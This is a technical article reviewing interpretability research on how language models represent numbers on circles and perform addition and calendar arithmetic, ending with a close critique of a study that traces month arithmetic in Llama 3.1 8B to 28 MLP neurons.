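With numbers, an experimenter can fix the shape before the search, because a number's position on a circle depends only on the number. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T. One turn covers T consecutive numbers, and numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a position. A Fourier feature is the pair of directions that hold the two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Weekdays and months, which repeat, need only one circle each. For ordinary numbers, several language models use circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 together. The period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the period-2 circle shows whether the number is even. (The period-2 circle needs only one direction, because its sine is zero for every whole number.)

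### Adding 27 and 45 with angles

To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles and drops any full turns.

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 45 | Sum | Angle of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 97.2° | 162° | 259.2° | 259.2° |

The period-100 circle would be enough to identify any answer below 100 if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so an error of 10 degrees shifts the answer by almost three. On the period-10 circle they are 36 degrees apart, and the same error does not change the last digit. Combining a rough estimate of 69 to 75 with a last digit of 2 gives 72. All four circles repeat after 100, so separating 72 from 172 requires another feature, such as a direction whose value grows steadily with the number.

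The network stores coordinates, not angles. The coordinates of the sum follow from two trigonometric identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the period-10 circle, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 45 is at (−1, 0). The angle-addition identities put their sum, 72, at (0.31, 0.95), the position of every number that ends in 2. Each term in the identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A linear map cannot multiply its inputs together, so the network would need an attention layer or the nonlinear function in an MLP.

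The idea comes from small transformers trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, trace it to Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 explained such a network by the addition of angles. Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the Clock later that year and found that some networks use a different one, the Pizza. The Pizza procedure works with half the combined angle, which a network can get by adding coordinates:

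cos α + cos β = 2 cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2)

For 27 and 45 on the period-10 circle, the sum of the two vectors points to 216 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72, as before. The sum's length depends on the difference between the two angles and is zero when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Both procedures start and end with numbers on circles, so finding the circles doesn't show which procedure a network uses.

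### Rough size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same features in a general language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of the test questions correctly. When the researchers converted its intermediate states into logits, the predictions between layers 20 and 30 were usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer.

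They then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer in the same way. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the answer. Others raised the logits of every number with the same remainder as the answer, such as all even numbers when the answer was 108. The strongest short periods were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the model's addition depends on these patterns, the researchers removed the part of each layer's output that affects the number logits at chosen frequencies. Components with periods longer than about 10 are called slow, and those with shorter periods are called fast.

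| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow components | Accuracy without fast components |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the proposed roles. Removing the slow components from the MLP layers produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the fast components from the attention layers produced answers that were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute remainders. But the MLP layers must also carry information about remainders, because removing their fast components lowers accuracy by under 2 points when the attention layers are intact, and by 51 points when the attention layers' fast components have already been removed.

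The circular, periodic number features came from pretraining. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from scratch did not have them. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it the pretrained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first block) and kept them fixed.

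### A periodic pattern is not enough

Several of the same researchers later showed that a strong Fourier component can be misleading. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. They also found them in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involve no model.

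A spike at period 10 shows that the average embeddings for the ten last digits differ. It doesn't show that the individual numbers form separate groups. Suppose a single coordinate stores a two-digit number as

e(n) = last digit + B × tens digit

With B = 0.01, the ten last digits are easy to tell apart. With B = 3, they are harder to tell apart because the values within each last-digit group are more spread out. For example, 7 and 14 both get the value 7. The averages for the last digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the period-10 component is equally strong. Linear discriminant analysis takes the spread within each group into account, but a Fourier spectrum does not.

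Fu and colleagues found this difference in networks of about 300 million parameters that they trained on identical text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It scored at chance on those of an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had the larger period-10 component. They also trained a transformer on text with every number replaced by a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. The spikes remained, but the probes scored at chance. Usable remainders must therefore come from the contexts in which numbers appear.

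### The helix

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the network uses the circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested them with patching. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and three models: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98.0%). For the state at the token of the first number, a, they proposed

h = C·B(a)
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₘ), sin(2πa/Tₘ)]

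The columns of the matrix C are directions in activation space. The coordinate along one direction grows steadily with a, and each period adds a circle. A line and one circle together make a helix, because the point moves along the line as it goes around the circle. The researchers also use "helix" for the version with several circles.

They chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum of GPT-J's states, and 100 because it was also strong and suits decimal numbers. The spectrum alone would have been an unreliable basis for this choice, because the period-2 spike appeared when they analysed 360 numbers and vanished with 361. To fit C, they reduced the states to 100 principal components, ran a linear regression on the nine functions in B(a), and converted the result back to the full width of the stream.

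For the test, they ran a problem a′ + b, replaced the state at a′ with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. This is stricter than an ordinary subspace swap, which leaves the rest of the base state in place. Here the nine functions of a had to supply everything. The alternatives were the real state for a, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine powers of a. The table gives GPT-J's results at the best layer for each method, as a percentage of the real state's effect. (On the remainder task the real state raised the logit by only 0.98, so small differences there look large.)

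| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did better than PCA, even though PCA starts from the real state and the helix starts only from the number. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It had no useful effect when they fitted it to numbers in a random order. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

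This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition and subtraction. PCA did better on division, multiplication and the equation, so the state must hold something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. The scores also measure changes in one logit, not how often the patched model gave the intended answer.

### The Clock procedure and its missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J adds in four steps:

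1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's state better than 27 principal components did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of them mainly carried a and b, five wrote the helix for a + b to the output, and four did some of both.

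The researchers also modelled the inputs to single MLP neurons, before the nonlinear function, as sums of linear terms and cosines in a, b and a + b. They selected 1% of the neurons (4,587) and set the others to their average values, and GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the selected neurons' inputs with the fitted formulas kept about 75% of that performance. Terms in a and b dominated up to layer 18, and terms in a + b did afterwards.

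Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the multiplication in the neurons, and neither could Nanda and colleagues in their much smaller network. The experiments therefore establish the form of the inputs and of the result, and the layers where one becomes the other. The Pizza procedure would also fit these findings, as would a memorised table of sums with its answers placed on circles. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

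GPT-J's mistakes fit a readout from circles. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Suppose the model scores each candidate n for 27 + 45 by its closeness to 72 on all four circles:

score(n) = Σ cos(2π(n − 72)/T)

The correct answer, 72, scores 4.00. Answers off by 10 score almost as high (3.81 for both 62 and 82), while 74 scores 1.49 and 73 only 1.12. Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but such errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. A model that combines a rough total with a last digit does not need a carry, which may be why the methods in *MIB* had so little success in isolating one.

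### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed that language models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. They trained probes to predict the cosine and sine of each digit's angle on its circle. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit of the number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens. Probes for most other bases stayed below about 20% accuracy, and probes that used a single circle for the whole number were correct less than 1% of the time.

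The probes can't distinguish a circle for the tens digit from a circle with period 100. The numbers 20 to 29 share one position on the tens-digit circle but cover an arc of 32 degrees on the period-100 circle. After a rotation of 16.2 degrees, every number on the period-100 circle lies within 16.2 degrees of the position for its tens digit. Decoding picks the nearest digit, so any error under 18 degrees still gives the right one.

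Levy and Geva's intervention has the same ambiguity. They moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it modulo 10. Doing this to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325, but so would half a turn on a period-100 circle. On prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", the intervention at layer 3 of Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half, typically missing the digit by one. A comparable edit along a linear direction for magnitude was exact less than 1% of the time.

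Levy and Geva suggest that Llama may hold other copies of the number, or may have passed on some of the information before layer 3. Several circles would also explain the near misses. Half a turn on the period-10 circle should change an odd number into an even one, but the period-2 direction still holds the old value. Under the scoring rule above, the highest-scoring answers are then 4 and 6 away from the original number, instead of the intended 5. For the tens digit, the intended answer still scores highest, but only by the narrow margin that separates 72 from 82.

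### Rules in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at MLP neurons instead of subspaces. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the second half of Llama's layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer were enough to compute the answers.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem and found recognisable patterns. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules together favour the right number, rather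 than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Switching off neurons from all the rules that fit a particular prompt lowered accuracy far more than switching off equally many neurons from rules that didn't fit. So the numbers in a problem are enough to predict which neurons matter for it. But people chose the rule categories, and a neuron counted as matching a rule if they overlapped by only 60%.

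Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found as one part of a more complex mechanism. They also point out that those findings came mainly from a model fine-tuned on addition, whereas their own models were not.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They trained a sparse dictionary to imitate the model's MLP layers and followed how its entries affect one another. On one path, entries for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate an entry for that pair of last digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". A parallel path starts from the numbers' rough sizes and leads to "the sum is near 92", and the two paths together give 95.

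When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path lost its activity, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. This is good evidence that the paths are separate, but the new last digits don't follow an obvious rule. The researchers suppressed each entry by reversing the sign of its activation, which takes the model outside its ordinary range.

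The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that had started around 1960. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Because the prediction changed by the right amount in an unrelated context, the effect is much harder to explain as a quirk of one prompt.

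### Circles read through a threshold

All these studies find that language models combine remainders, or last digits, with information about size. They differ on how the models do the addition. The Clock procedure adds angles with a general formula, while the pair entries in Claude amount to a memorised addition table for single digits.

The two descriptions can apply to the same neurons. Consider an MLP neuron that computes

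ReLU(cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10) − 1.9)

If a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, the cosines add up to 2 and the neuron is active. For any other pair of last digits, they add up to at most 1.81, so the neuron stays at zero. The neuron's inputs come from two circles, and its output corresponds to one entry in an addition table. A hundred such neurons, one for each pair of last digits, could write the cosine and sine of every possible sum into the residual stream without using the trigonometric identities. Similarly, the range rule ReLU(cos(2π(n − 30)/100) − 0.8) is active for n from 20 to 40, but it is also active from 120 to 140 unless a linear term suppresses it.

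On this reading, circles describe the residual stream and rules describe the MLP neurons that read from it. This doesn't account for some important entries the Anthropic researchers found, such as one for sums that begin with 95, which periodic functions describe poorly. It also doesn't settle whether models have learned an algorithm. If models use a table, disabling the neurons for 6 and 9 should impair their answers to 36 + 59 but not to 36 + 58. If many neurons jointly compute the products in the identities, the damage should spread over many pairs of digits. The knockout experiments by Nikankin and colleagues favour the table, since the damage was greatest where a rule applied, but they tested broad rules rather than single pairs of digits.

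### Comparing quantities with units

A similar question arises when models compare numbers, as Alpaca did with prices. In the study by Sasaki and colleagues, the question "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" has an exact solution in logarithms:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numerals and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units. With base-10 logarithms, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. All the models they tested became less accurate as the margin approached zero.

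The researchers tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. The exact margin explained 69% of the variance, while two cruder facts, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For margins within 0.2 of zero, the exact margin explained 2% and the two facts explained 76%. The margin can't explain much in that range because it hardly varies, but the 76% shows that the model's preference depends heavily on the cruder facts even when the exact difference is tiny.

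The causal model with separate variables for the two differences scored highest in the researchers' swaps. It still scored highest when they tested every causal model on the same test pairs, with an IIA of 0.89 compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for the alternatives. Random rotations scored about 0.5, as did the learned rotation when the researchers exchanged the sources for the two subspaces.

Sasaki and colleagues interpret both results as support for a bag of heuristics. The swaps support only the narrower claim that the language model handles numerals and units separately. They do not show that it reduces either difference to a crude comparison, because a causal model that adds the two exact differences always gives the right answer and so is not a heuristic. One could test for a crude comparison by running DAS with a causal model whose variables hold only the signs of the differences, using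 pairs on which it and the exact sum predict different answers.

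## Calendar arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, from hypothesis to neurons

Calendar questions also let an experimenter test two causal models against each other. A language model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving half a turn around a circle of months, or by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and converting 14 to February. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) investigated which method Llama 3.1 8B uses. They started from a hypothesis about circles and ended with 28 individual neurons, using whole-state patching, DAS, probes, steering and ablation (switching neurons off).

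### Two routes from August to February

Rotation was the natural guess because language models store months on a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE entries with similar directions and plotted the part of each state that a group accounts for. Weekdays and months appeared in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

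They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Four months from January is". They used a probe to locate the circle within the first five principal components of the states at the month's token. They then moved the state to another month's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole state did. They concluded that the models use the circles for modular arithmetic.

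On a circle of 12 months, August is at 240 degrees and six months are 180 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of February. But moving the state from August to October should change the answer from February to April whether the model then rotates or adds. If m is the number of the month and n the offset, the two causal models are

rotation: R = (m + n) mod 12, answer = month R
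addition: S = m + n, answer = month (S mod 12)

For the question "What is six months after August?", R is 2 and S is 14. For "What is one month after January?", both are 2. A network that rotates should therefore have the same intermediate value for both questions, while one that adds should have different values.

Feucht and colleagues tested months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of two numbers up to 100. In the calendar tasks, offsets went up to twice the cycle length, and the last two columns of the table cover all of them.

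| Task | Accuracy, offsets up to one cycle | Accuracy, offsets up to two cycles | Sum within the first cycle | Sum beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

Llama got 97% of the plain sums right. Even for offsets of up to 12 months, its 82% accuracy breaks down into 100% for answers in the same year and 67% for answers in the next. A model that rotates around a circle should not show this gap, because a circle has no starting point and passing December should be no harder than passing June.

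This is only weak evidence for addition. When Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, it answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly. They worded the questions differently and compared only the logits of valid answers.

### Where the month and the offset meet

The researchers first patched whole states to find the right token. In the weekday task, they took the last token's state at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" and put it in place of the last token's state in "five days after Thursday". In 81% of these swaps, Llama combined the new offset with the old day, which in this example gives two days after Thursday, or Saturday. The last token therefore held the offset by layer 15 but not yet the day. From about layer 18, the same swap transferred the whole answer.

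They then ran DAS at the last token, before and after every MLP, with separate subspaces for the starting month, the offset and the answer. Suppose the base is "one month after July" and the source is "three months after January". Swapping the month should give February, swapping the offset should give October, and swapping the answer should give April. These results all differ from each other and from the base answer, August.

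| Task | Dimensions | Starting value, before MLP 18 | Offset, before MLP 18 | Answer, after MLP 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 8 | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 8 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 14–16 | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 15–16 | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's main text reports IIA above 95% for both inputs in the calendar tasks, which is slightly higher than the detailed scores for months and hours. IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points immediately after the MLP, so this MLP probably combines the month with the offset. The residual stream may still contain the month, however.

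In plain addition, DAS could not isolate either number nearly as well, so these scores alone are weaker evidence that all four tasks share a mechanism. The held-out pairs are also an easy test because they reuse prompts from training. Llama answered only 70 of the weekday prompts correctly, which allows 4,900 ordered pairs, and the researchers sampled 4,096 pairs per task and split them at random.

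DAS within one task also can't distinguish rotation from addition. Suppose the answer to one month question is February, and we copy its answer subspace into a second month question. The model's answer changes to February whether the subspace holds a position on the month circle or the number 14, because later layers convert 14 to February.

The researchers looked for the month circle using the probing method of Engels and colleagues. They found the circle for the starting month at that month's token across layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although DAS could already swap the answer after layer 18. This suggests that the addition doesn't take place on the month circle. But they searched only five principal components, so they could have missed a circle that accounts for little of the variation.

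The circles do affect later computation. Wurgaft and colleagues shifted Llama's answers smoothly by moving states along such a curve at layer 28, after the conversion. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the same kind of movement at layer 2 changes the output in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change between weekdays. When a text was ambiguous between two days, the state moved towards the centre of the circle instead of to a point between the days. They describe the weekdays as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. A model could still rotate from one discrete state to another, so this result doesn't settle whether Llama uses rotation.

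Similar caution applies to number comparison. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Sai Sumedh R., 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers mostly through linear representations, even though its states for numbers also form curves.

### Swapping between sums and calendar questions

The decisive test swaps states between tasks. Plain addition has no cycle, so later layers leave a sum of 14 as 14. The researchers merged the answer subspaces DAS had found separately for two tasks and swapped the merged subspace at every layer, with no further training.

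With "6+8=" as the source and any month question as the base, the addition model predicts February. At layer 18, swaps of this kind gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, this rate was about as high as Llama's ordinary accuracy on sums in the same range. Llama didn't output the number 14, except in the hours task, where the answers are also numbers.

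In the other direction, the source was a month question and the base was a plain sum. For "six months after August", the expected output is 14 (8 + 6). More than 60% of these swaps gave the expected number, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but swapping in their states made Llama output 3 and 15 respectively. A state that held only March, even as the number 3, could not produce both outputs.

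This is much stronger evidence than a high IIA within one task. DAS learned each subspace from pairs within a single task, so training never rewarded a match between 14 and February. The model could also reach 14 by holding 8 and 6 separately and adding them in later layers, but the drop in IIA for the starting month makes this unlikely.

The method also worked on questions that Llama had answered wrongly. In 63% of swaps from these questions, Llama output the correct sum (for "twenty months after October", this would be 30). Many of its errors must therefore occur when it converts the sum to a month. Accuracy on month questions fits this explanation, since it falls from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

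The swaps from calendar questions to sums unexpectedly raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and 114 sometimes became the most likely answer. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are always small. The number circles would allow this confusion, since they all repeat after 100. Nobody has tested this explanation of the "+100 echo".

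With weekdays, Llama's outputs were also shifted by 4 throughout, such as 10 when the expected sum was 6. The researchers therefore numbered Monday as 5 when they swapped between weekdays and sums. In the steering experiments, they got the most consistent results with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days. The weekday results are weaker evidence because the researchers chose both numberings after seeing results.

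### Steering with probes trained on sums

If layer 18 holds the sum, its state should match the sum's position on the circles for ordinary numbers. The table gives the remainders for six months after August.

| Period | August (8) | Offset (6) | Sum (14) | February (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |

The researchers trained linear probes on plain addition to predict the cosine and sine of the sum for every period up to 150, and recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When applied to calendar questions, the same probes again arranged the states in circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even though their training data contained no months or weekdays.

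To test whether the circles affect the answer, the researchers used the probes to set a new sum s′. On each circle, they replaced the state's coordinates with

(αr cos(2πs′/T), αr sin(2πs′/T))

where r is the original distance from the centre and α is a scaling factor. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, steering moved probability to the intended answer in all four tasks.

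The researchers needed α = 10 for this. On the period-10 circle, moving from 7 to 6 at the normal radius r covers 0.62r. With α = 10, the state moves 9.2r, about 15 times as far, and ends up ten times as far from the centre as it started. An effect at that distance shows that later layers respond to these directions, but it doesn't show that the normal signal is strong enough to determine the answer.

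Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the researchers' own summary for a wider audience, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The results for individual prompts were also noisy. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Because the month targets were all between 1 and 12, this experiment didn't test whether Llama converts a steered sum of 14 to February.

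*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found an effect without enlarging the circles. The researchers used DAS on arithmetic, then swapped only the directions that lined up best with Fourier features. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered 84% of the effect of swapping the full subspace, which suggests that the number circles matter at their normal size too. In Gemma 4 12B, it recovered only 23%. But Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the researchers examined it at layer 43 of 48, close to the output, so the two models may differ less in earlier layers.

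In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the circles to train Llama. The original model correctly answered 36.3% of month questions with sums up to 96. They fine-tuned it to bring its layer-18 states closer to ideal base-10 circles for the month and the offset, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers.

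However, copying only the improved circle coordinates into the original model gave 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Cleaner circles are therefore not enough to correct the answers, as one would expect if many errors come from the later conversion. The fine-tuning must also have changed something outside the circles.

### Finding 28 neurons

Each of the 14,336 neurons in the layer-18 MLP has two vectors that read from the residual stream, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, and one output vector d. Its activation is

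SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron adds this activation times d to the stream.

To find the neurons that write the sum, the researchers measured how much of each output vector lies in the answer subspace that DAS had found:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A random vector would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. Only a few neurons scored much higher. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 after looking at the distribution for plain addition. That threshold selected 28 neurons for addition, or 0.2% of the layer. It also selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

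The researchers then set the activations of the 28 neurons to zero, or kept only those and set the rest of the layer's MLP neurons to zero. The calendar results below are for offsets of up to one cycle. (The accuracies of the unaltered model differ slightly from those given earlier.)

| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
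| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks, but accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the network must also contribute. When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the additional errors in plain addition occurred when both numbers were large. The researchers think the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

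Reversing the sign of the 28 activations lowered accuracy even more than removing them did. Accuracy on plain addition fell to 3%, presumably because the reversal moves the sum to the opposite side of each circle. Removing the neurons also affected questions with new wording, lowering accuracy on one other weekday template from 95% to 50%.

### How the neurons add

Each neuron's average activation rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Its output vector lies mainly in the plane of the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points roughly to the position for that remainder. The other groups do the same on their own circles.

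The two period-2 neurons help Llama distinguish even sums from odd ones. Removing only these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

The multiplication in the activation formula may explain how the neurons combine two numbers. In the calendar tasks, the gate value of about 17 of the 28 neurons depends mainly on one input and the up value mainly on the other. For example, one period-5 neuron has a high gate value if the starting hour is a multiple of five, and a high up value if the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The angle-addition identities require products of this kind, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J.

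The activations don't exactly follow the identities, though, and in plain addition all 28 neurons read both numbers through both vectors. The neurons also aren't a table with one neuron for each pair of inputs. Period 5 has 25 possible pairs of remainders but only six neurons, so each neuron has to contribute to many sums.

### From a rotated subspace back to neurons

The search began with directions that don't line up with neurons and ended with a short list of neurons, but the two results describe different vectors. The DAS subspace is in the residual stream, while the 28 neurons are inside an MLP layer, where the neuron axes have a special role. Each neuron's output vector is a direction in the residual stream, and several of these vectors together produce a position on a circle, so the sum is spread over several neurons even though few are involved.

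So needing a rotation in the residual stream doesn't show that the computation is spread over thousands of neurons. After finding a subspace, it's worth checking which MLP neurons write to it, which takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. One could also start from the neurons, as Arora and colleagues did when they found small groups of neurons for steps such as identifying the state a city is in. In the calendar study, however, it was the swaps between tasks that showed that the neurons compute the number 14 and not the month February.

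There is also independent evidence that models reuse arithmetic neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the most important neurons for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems. The overlap is greatest among about the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declines as more neurons are included.

### Which controls the study included

| Control | Calendar study |
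|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | Used to find the token and the approximate layers |
| Other sites | DAS and swaps between tasks at every layer |
| Rival causal model | Tested by swapping between tasks |
| Transfer | New tasks for the subspaces and probes, new wording for the neurons |
| Random subspace | Used only to judge how much the learned subspaces overlap |
| Random neurons | Not reported |
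| Neuron-aligned baseline for DAS | Not reported |
| Untrained network or arbitrary labels | Not reported |

The most important missing control is in the steering experiment, where equally large pushes in random directions would have shown how much of the effect comes from the size of the push. An untrained network would show how much of the IIA within each task DAS can create by itself, but it would hardly change how we interpret the swaps between tasks, which involved no additional training. Removing 28 of the other neurons at random would probably have little effect, because removing all 14,308 of them lowered accuracy on plain addition by only about 8 points.

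DAS also trained with cross-entropy, which can make the learned effects larger than the network's own, and the accuracies reported here don't show whether this happened. Swapping the 28 neurons' activations between "6+8=" and a month question would require neither a learned subspace nor a tenfold push. If these neurons carry the sum, Llama's answer should move towards February.
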